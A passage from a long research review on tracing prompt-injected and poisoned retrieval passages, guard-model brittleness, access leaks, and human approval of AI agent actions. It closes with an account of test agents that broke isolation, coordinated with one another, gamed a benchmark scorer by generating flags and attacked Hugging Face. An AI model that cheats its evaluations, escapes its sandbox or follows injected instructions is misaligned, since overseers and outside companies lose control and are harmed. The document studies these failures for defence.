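4. It searches again without the planted passages, and continues until it has found five harmless ones.

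The operator can then delete the planted passages and ask the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three public sets of questions, two of them drawn from real Google and Bing searches. For each question, the attacker planted five passages that contained either false information or an instruction to give a certain answer. The researchers collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the harmless ones. In further tests, attackers tried to disguise their passages by inserting the correct answer or a claim that the passage would lead to the correct answer. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the planted passages.

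Each report involves at least five harmless passages. At the 2.7% false-positive rate, at least one of them would be wrongly flagged in about one report in eight, if the errors are independent. A person should therefore check a flagged passage before deleting it.

A bigger concern is that every reported answer in these tests was the one the attacker wanted. RAGForensics checks whether a passage supports the reported answer, so it would probably treat a handbook page that was merely outdated like a planted one. If an employee mistakenly reported the correct answer, "six years", as wrong, it could flag the correct page. The false accusation rates don't cover either case.

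Repeating the search also works only while the attacker's page is still in the collection. If the attacker removes the page before the search is repeated, RAGForensics will find nothing. A retrieval trace that kept the text of each passage would still contain the attacker's text.

### RAGCharacter: hiding text and running the model again

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which first logs an ordinary run. It records the ranked search results, the passages that went into the prompt and their positions, the full prompt, and the answer. This logging requires no extra calls to the model.

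The second pass hides parts of the logged prompt and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. In Cui and Liu's example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. The first passage in the prompt correctly names Canberra, and the second describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital. The third is planted and gives Sydney as the capital, and the model answers "Sydney".

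1. RAGCharacter first tries a shortcut. It hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and runs the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, and selects the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Within that passage, it tests up to five sentences and, if necessary, up to 12 shorter phrases.
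4. It repeatedly halves the best candidate to find a shorter piece of text whose removal still suppresses the answer.

If the wrong answer persists, RAGCharacter keeps the selected text hidden and starts another round, with a default limit of three rounds. In the example, hiding "Sydney" in the second passage would probably not change the answer, because the planted passage would still supply it. The method can therefore distinguish a passage that merely contains the wrong answer from one that leads the model to give it.

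Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models, using the Google and Bing questions and more than 11.5 million passages. Between 0% and 23% of the characters RAGCharacter highlighted were not part of the planted text, depending on the attack and question set. Its F1 score, calculated over characters on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.69 to 0.98. Results were worse on the Bing questions, where accuracy often fell further as more passages were added to the prompt.

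They also adapted RAGForensics to highlight characters and compared it with RAGCharacter on four of the models. Between 29% and 81% of the characters highlighted by the adapted version were harmless, compared with at most 18% for RAGCharacter. This doesn't show that the original RAGForensics is poor at its own task of finding whole passages. Its 2.7% false accusation rate also can't be compared with RAGCharacter's 23%, because the first is a share of all harmless passages and the second is a share of the flagged text.

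The scores are also weak evidence of how well hiding text identifies a cause. RAGCharacter outputs both the text it reports as evidence and the text that suppressed the answer when hidden. The accuracy scores are for the reported text, which the software normally finds by searching a passage for the words of the wrong answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour attacks in which the planted text explicitly contains the wrong answer. A passage that led the model to a false conclusion without stating it would be harder to trace.

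The scores cover only answers that matched a planted claim. On the Bing questions, the four open-weight models gave such answers in 42% to 69% of cases. In another 27% to 48%, their answers matched no planted claim. Some of those may have been correct, but the study doesn't separate correct answers from errors that traceback couldn't explain. GPT-5-mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time on both question sets, which left few answers to trace.

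### Someone has to notice the wrong answer

Both methods start from a suspicious answer. Zhang and colleagues simulated user reports by selecting answers that matched the attacker's. Cui and Liu also expect reports to come from users or monitoring, but in their experiments the second pass began automatically when an answer matched text in a retrieved passage. This is reasonable when the researchers know which claims they planted. In ordinary use, good answers also match the passages they come from, so a match can't be used to flag bad ones.

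Output checking and retrieval logging therefore complement each other. Once a user, an expert or an output monitor notices that "three years" is wrong, the retrieval trace narrows the search to five passages. Nobody has a reason to look for the planted page in the log until someone notices the error. Without a trace, the operator may be unable to tell whether the answer came from a planted page, an outdated one or the model's training data.

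A weakness of this pairing is that people often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them the least likely to report an error. An operator could compensate by regularly asking questions with known answers, such as the retention period for payroll records, and tracing any answer that changes unexpectedly.

An investigation can also start from an action. In the supplier case, the reply was true, so there was no wrong answer to report. But if someone noticed the email on the mail server, an investigator could remove the supplier's letter from the logged prompt, disconnect the email tool, and rerun the model to see whether it still proposed the email. If it didn't, that would be stronger evidence that the letter prompted the email than the letter's presence in the prompt alone. Neither study tested traceback on tool calls.

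### Giving retrieved passages to a guard

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a guard model can become less reliable if an operator gives it the retrieved passages during the run to avoid waiting for a report. The researchers gave five guards 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless and the requests did not change, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. To test the guards on replies, the researchers kept each reply fixed and varied only whether the passages appeared with the request.

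On average, the guards changed their verdicts on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of replies. For requests, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts on replies by hand, and 64% of those also went from right to wrong.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests, changing its verdict on 24% of them. For every 1,000 harmful requests, adding the passages would make it miss about 215 that it had previously caught and catch about 25 that it had previously missed.

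A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect, and even randomly chosen passages changed many verdicts. With harmless requests, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were errors. This fits She and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary encyclopaedia text makes guards more likely to answer "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some real dangers.

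Two simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning reduced one guard's rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the rate for all five on replies, but on requests it raised the share of changes that were for the worse in four of the five.

These results support checking the reply for harmful content separately from the retrieved passages, but they don't mean that passages are useless to every monitor. The researchers deliberately chose passages that had no bearing on whether a request or reply was harmful. A monitor that checks a claim such as "three years" against its sources has to read them.

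### Documents the user has no right to see

In cases of wrongful access, the document may be genuine and the answer accurate. Suppose an employee asks whether to apply for a transfer to the Leeds office. The assistant retrieves a confidential plan to close the office and replies, "You may want to consider other locations." The reply contains no quotation, name or figure from the plan, so even an output monitor with a copy of the plan might classify it as ordinary caution.

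Checks for copied text are a poor defence against leaks of hidden facts. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a guard against short runs of copied text eliminated all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could adapt over three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The paper also surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, only 21 of which used the disclosure or reconstruction of protected content as their main measure.

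The measure used can also miss indirect leaks. *Permit* (2026) tests a way to control what a model reveals at different permission levels. It counts a leak only when the reply contains text that matches a forbidden field, so it would not count the Leeds advice as a leak.

It is safer to keep the plan out of the prompt because, as the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, permission rules can do little to constrain what a model writes once it has the text. Several experiments have therefore measured which documents the search returns rather than which words appear in the reply.

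In *Securing the Agent* (2026), searches without an access check leaked other customers' data on 52% of queries. The test data was artificial and different customers' documents were very similar, so the rate in a real company could be much lower. Filtering the results after the search stopped the leaks, but the top five results then included only 0.2% of the relevant material in a collection of 50,000 passages, compared with all of it in a collection of 100. Other customers' passages had presumably filled the list before the filter removed them. Databases that apply the access rule during the search avoid this problem. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) also reports that access rules in the database eliminated leaks between customers in a test with 50,000 documents.

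*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found a similar contrast for the notes agents keep between sessions. Without access limits, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained at least one forbidden item. When the software checked permissions before ranking the notes, none of 200,000 prompts did. The design guarantees that result if the software works correctly, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. It cannot show that the permissions were right.

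*Privacy Conductor* (2026) warns that ranking sensitive documents before checking permissions can reveal something about their contents. Its design first identifies candidate documents and decides which ones the user may see, using only their labels and the user's relation to them. It then fetches the permitted documents and adds them to the prompt.

A retrieval trace could record each of these steps and the user's rights at the time. The reply about Leeds would be the same in all the cases below, but the trace would point to different explanations.

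| Entry for the closure plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the prompt, with no access decision | The filter did not run |
| Allowed under the assistant's own account | The filter checked the wrong identity |
| Allowed under the employee's account | Someone gave the plan overly broad permissions, or the employee was entitled to see it |
| Refused, and absent from the prompt | The advice had another source, such as a news story |

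To show wrongful access, an investigator doesn't have to prove that the plan influenced the advice, because the access is itself the failure. But the operator also has to restrict access to the log of refused documents, because a title such as "Leeds closure plan" reveals the secret.

### Retrieved, used and cited

For a wrong answer, by contrast, the investigator needs to know what influenced the model. A retrieval trace can show that a passage was available to the model, but not whether the passage influenced the answer.

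| Status of the passage | Evidence | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | It appears in the search results | Did it go into the prompt? |
| In the prompt | The logged prompt contains it | Did it affect the answer? |
| Used | The answer changes when the investigator hides it | Was the change due to chance, or to some other effect of altering the prompt? |
| Cited | The reply names it as a source | Did the model rely on it? |

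Hiding a passage can also fail to reveal that the model used it. If five planted passages all contain the same false claim, the answer may stay the same when only one is hidden, so an investigator who tests them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. RAGCharacter reduces this problem by keeping earlier selections hidden in later rounds, but three rounds may not be enough for five passages. The test also requires access to the original model, since a newer version may react differently to the same prompt.

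Cui and Liu limit their conclusions to the logged prompt. If the operator deletes a planted sentence and rebuilds the index, the next search may return different passages, including another planted one. The operator should therefore run the question through the whole system again after the repair.

Citations are weaker evidence because the model writes them. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they had the model explain which passages it had used and then treated those passages as planted. This method missed between 17% and 33% of the planted passages that contained false information, and at most 1.6% of those that contained direct instructions. Some of the explanations that missed passages may still have been accurate, since the model may have needed only one of five passages with the same claim. But an operator who deleted only the passages the model named would have left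 others in the collection that could produce the same answer.

Commercial systems already provide many of these sources and citations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor and control AI systems in use, based on vendors' documentation from May 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered retrieval tools with some form of source attribution, and Ansari rates retrieval logging as "currently deployable", meaning only that the commercial basis for it exists. Most of the features he lists attach sources to retrieved text or to answers but do not fully record what entered the prompt.

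None of the four vendors' records were tamper-evident, so someone with enough access could change an entry without leaving a sign. Ansari assessed retrieval logging against 12 combinations of an adversary's role and capability. He judged it adequate against none, partly adequate against four, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, although a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms.

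A hash chain could make later changes to the list of passages detectable, but it wouldn't correct a false citation or restore an entry that the software never wrote. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, for example, left some file accesses out of its audit log.

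## Studies of people approving agent actions

An approval record can be complete and unaltered without showing what the person thought they were agreeing to. In the supplier case, it would not show whether the officer who clicked "Allow" understood that a price spreadsheet was about to leave the company. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent is running. How much a click proves depends on whether the person could have recognised a harmful request from what was on the screen, and whether they were likely to look.

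### A permitted email that breaks the user's rule

Even a careful reader would sometimes approve a harmful request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent follows it by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would break the user's rule, because it contains the raw rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

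This is a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps or to the files it depends on. A local violation is visible in the proposed call and its arguments. The email in the supplier case was a local violation, so showing the officer the outside address might have prevented it. In the invoice case, showing the auditor's address would not help because the address is correct.

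### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen people see affects their approval decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, six of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

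The plain prompt contained only a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. It quoted the restriction, placed the file's history beside the pending transfer, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the email would send it to the approved auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, and reviewers could open the events behind the statement.

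| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

These figures give a rough measure of how well an approval indicates that a request is legitimate. Reviewers were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one with the plain prompt, and 3.6 times as likely with the consequence summary. Refusals were better evidence, since about 84% of the requests that reviewers refused were unsafe, whether they saw the plain prompt or the summary.

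Most of the improvement came from adding information. The first two screens also left out the user's rule, so part of the gain may come from showing the rule rather than the history. A user who had written the rule an hour earlier might do better with a plain prompt than the volunteers did.

It is uncertain whether organising the same facts differently helps. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, the estimated reduction with the summary was 7.9 percentage points. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

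The safer screens also had drawbacks. Reviewers took about twice as long with the summary as with the plain prompt, and approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 110. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the summary or the log. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

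A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the last study, a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

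In the first of these studies, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. Checking the cart would have corrected the mistake, but more detail from the agent might not have.

### Tracing a file back to its sources

The Cumulative Consent Ledger needs a monitor that can work out where a file came from without relying on the agent's account. A recorder captures each call, its arguments, the resources involved and the observed effects. A tracker then links files according to whether the agent derived one from another, copied it or gave someone access to it. When the agent writes a new file, the tracker applies a union rule:

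L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are the inputs the tracker observed, and L is the set of recorded ancestors. The new file inherits every ancestor of every input. If the agent builds report.csv from a blank template and the raw invoice rows, the rows stay in its ancestry even if the agent copied only one of them. This deliberately cautious rule keeps sensitive sources in the record, but it also keeps sources whose contents never reached the new file.

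Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because the permitted totals also come from the raw rows. A file of totals and a file of copied rows can have the same ancestors. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file and compare that with the user's rule. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**, if the record of the file's history is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the projected effect breaks the rule.
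- **Allowed**, otherwise.

The separate "unknown" verdict prevents the monitor from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. When used as a gate, the monitor blocks both unknowns and violations.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where a run's next action would break a rule. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. The 240 points came from five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 240 independent cases.

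The monitor depended heavily on its accumulated record of earlier steps. The full version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without that record. When the monitor kept the record but gave general warnings about sensitive actions instead of comparing them with the user's rule, it caught 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

With the monitor as a gate, an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of malicious runs, down from 43.3%. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both models are small, and a stronger agent that followed fewer injections would benefit less from the gate.

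Incomplete logs made the monitor much less effective. With only some of the events available, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. A company whose tools don't all log to the same place could face the same choice between missing violations and blocking harmless work. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and marking which evidence is missing.

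The researchers did not test the monitor and the reviewers together. The volunteers saw consequence statements written for the scenarios, but a working monitor would sometimes get these statements wrong. If it failed to link report.csv to the raw rows, its summary would also omit those rows, and a reviewer might approve the email with more confidence than before. The researchers recommend a further study with deliberately wrong summaries.

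### Approval rates in commercial products

Half of the requests in the screen study broke a rule. In ordinary use, harmful requests are much rarer and prompts far more numerous, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop examining requests because they see so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

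A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a model that reviews actions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of them, a rate that fatigue can't explain. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

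An Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but people who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner and so be overrepresented in the later group.

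The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing human approval with its own classifier. People might be more careful with their own work. But reviewers in the screen study refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a plain prompt, perhaps because judging requests was their whole task, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers, as they do most users, while they were doing something else.

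Careful review would also take a lot of time. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions by Codex, 720 would have required a person's approval under the manual setting. Those decisions would take about 6.6 hours at the median time for the consequence summary, and more than three hours even at the speed of the plain prompt.

Vendors have responded by giving many of these decisions to models. In the same example, OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions and rejected seven, and only three reached a person. Anthropic's classifier has been the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans since August 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviews they could neither inspect nor control.

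Automatic reviewers can also misjudge whether a user has consented to an action. The version of Anthropic's classifier described in the earlier post missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

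### Reports of damaged files

Reports from users describe what can happen when approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness. Agents had erased home directories, overwritten source code and leaked passwords.

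User review contributed to 105 of the reports. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of them, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some overlap. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so better approval screens would address only part of the problem.

The uninformative prompts often contained the exact command, but a person can read such a command in full and still not know what it will change. For example, a prompt might ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense script with several commands. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for a whole type of file edit.

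Public reports can't show how often approval works, because people write about losing a project but rarely about rejecting an action that would have deleted one. Victims also can't report leaks they never notice. Among reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it at once, though this may partly reflect which failures people report.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting users review a command's effects after it runs but before its changes become permanent. Their file system, YoloFS, holds changes in a separate area and gives the user a list of modified, deleted and renamed files to accept or discard. It still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. With this design,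 an approval record could list the actual changes rather than a command that might cause them. However, YoloFS covers only files, so it could not recall the invoice email.

### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the real figures are probably worse.

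Practitioners focus on requests that look dangerous. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% are more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense for individual requests but does little to prevent cumulative violations. In the invoice case, the agent had to read the raw rows to do its job, and that request would not have looked wrong.

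One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected. An investigator would have to compare the approval request with the tool-call log to tell whether the interviewee had misunderstood the request or the agent had run a different action from the one approved.

### Rules written in advance

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task.

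The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. It blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the first group, which decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

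Participants mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They later approved 133 of the 199 actions they were asked about under these rules. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. The agent therefore carried out 148 actions beyond the task, 133 of which people had approved when asked.

| Action beyond the task | Approved when deciding on everything | Approved when a model referred actions | Approved after setting rules |
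|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The approval rates in the last column are somewhat inflated, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But this can't explain the whole difference, since the agent carried out 60% of all the actions beyond the task in the rules group and only 40% in the first group. The study does not establish the cause, because the three designs differed in several ways and assignment was not fully random, as Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone.

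Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Someone who knowingly agrees to let an agent call the airport has given it permission for something the original task did not include. The invoice case differs because the user had explicitly forbidden the result and the request concealed it. A reviewer can distinguish the two from an approval record only if it includes the user's original instructions and what the person saw.

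### What makes an approval record useful evidence

For the invoice case, a useful approval record might contain the following.

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | The rule "summary totals only", the file's history and the full text of the prompt | Whether the reviewer could have recognised the violation |
| Exact arguments | Email tool, auditor's address, report.csv and a code calculated from its contents | Which version of the file the reviewer approved |
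| Who decided, and for how much | The user, for this email only | Whether a person judged this action, or a classifier or earlier permission allowed it |
| Time taken | 4 seconds | Whether there was time to read the screen |
| What ran | Same address and same file code | Whether the agent carried out the approved action |

The code matters because an agent could change report.csv after the approval without changing its name. The scope matters because users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains. Under a session-wide approval, the agent could send a second file that nobody has looked at.

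Decision time is more useful for casting doubt on an approval than for supporting it. Someone who approves a 12-step history in one second almost certainly hasn't read it, but someone who takes 40 seconds may have read it or may have been distracted. Any threshold also has to account for how much there is to read. Participants in Yan's first group spent only about eight seconds per action, but their prompts were short.

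The last field should come from the tool-call log or, preferably, the mail server, because the approval software may have a record only of the request it showed the person. A gate can also block any action that differs from the approved request. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact arguments the person reviewed, and check again if those arguments change.

Even a record with all these fields shows only that someone had a fair chance to understand the request. Reviewers who were given the consequence summary still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. An operator could estimate how reliable its own approvals are by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking test request that can't run, as Anthropic did, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

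## Incidents and logging gaps in deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which runs were faulty because they had caused the faults themselves. After a real incident, someone has to notice the problem and then investigate it with whatever records exist. For each incident, it helps to ask which record revealed the problem, how long that took, and which record was missing.

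The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Hugging Face was a working commercial service, but the agents were not a deployed product, so the case is better evidence of how reliable records are during an attack than of how ordinary assistants behave.

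### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified weakness. To pass, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that the attack worked. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

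Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without attacking the software. Checking their final answers would have been little use, because a submission with a generated flag would have been identical to an honest one. As METR understands it, OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have submitted a generated one and passed.

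The agents' reasoning shows that they expected a stricter scorer that would read the whole transcript. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face, which had a log of the commands but not the reasoning, had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. The commands were compatible with both explanations. The reasoning gave investigators additional evidence of the agents' purpose, though it isn't conclusive.

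### What the figure of 17,600 actions counts

Press reports put the attack at about 17,600 actions, a figure that comes from Hugging Face. Its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, in about 6,280 groups.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of the count. It covers the actions Hugging Face was "able to recover" from the agents' logs on a code sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) that they used during the attack. The figure is therefore a count of surviving log entries.

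The count starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the replay still shows the activity as contained in a third party's sandbox, so it does not measure how many actions the agents took inside Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak of internal data from a Hugging Face production machine came at 04:38 on 11 July.

The count of 17,613 actions probably also leaves out much of what the agents did elsewhere. It works out to about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which seems low given that most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) referred to "tens of thousands of automated actions" but also to a log of just over 17,000 events.

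### Four days from disclosure to attribution

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through environment records. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals from different systems, and several signals together revealed the attack. The agents lost access on 13 July, a little over two days after the first confirmed leak. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response had been too slow.

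Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from the recovered log, and reports that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that plans to use a model to analyse its logs after an attack should check beforehand that the model's safety filters won't block them.

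When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the connection emerged on 20 July. An alert the day before had led OpenAI staff to investigate suspicious activity on the company's systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July.

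Hugging Face had evidence of the damage but no transcripts from the agents, while OpenAI had the transcripts but had not connected them with the intrusion. The two companies made the connection by comparing their records. The credentials linked those records the way a shared ID links the records of a single run, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

Attribution also depended partly on chance, because the alert of 19 July concerned activity that, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day, attribution might have taken longer than four days. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the server name, so it is unclear whether that clue could have led to OpenAI sooner.

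### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack, and its staff had looked into some of them.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed it, but the significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
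| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed, then an unauthorised user and other changes on the server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice several signs and act on them. For the 27 June alert, the failure was mostly in the decision that followed. The network record showed the activity two weeks before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, and responders identified the right test and server. A more complete log would have helped only if it had changed how serious they thought the activity was.

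The agents' messages and reasoning might have done that. A network scan can look like one agent trying too hard at a hacking test, but the messages showed agents sharing credentials and methods. OpenAI already used language models to monitor agents' reasoning, but mainly when its staff used agents for coding, and less in research tests like these.

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what had happened, and it gives no false alarm rate for either monitor. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

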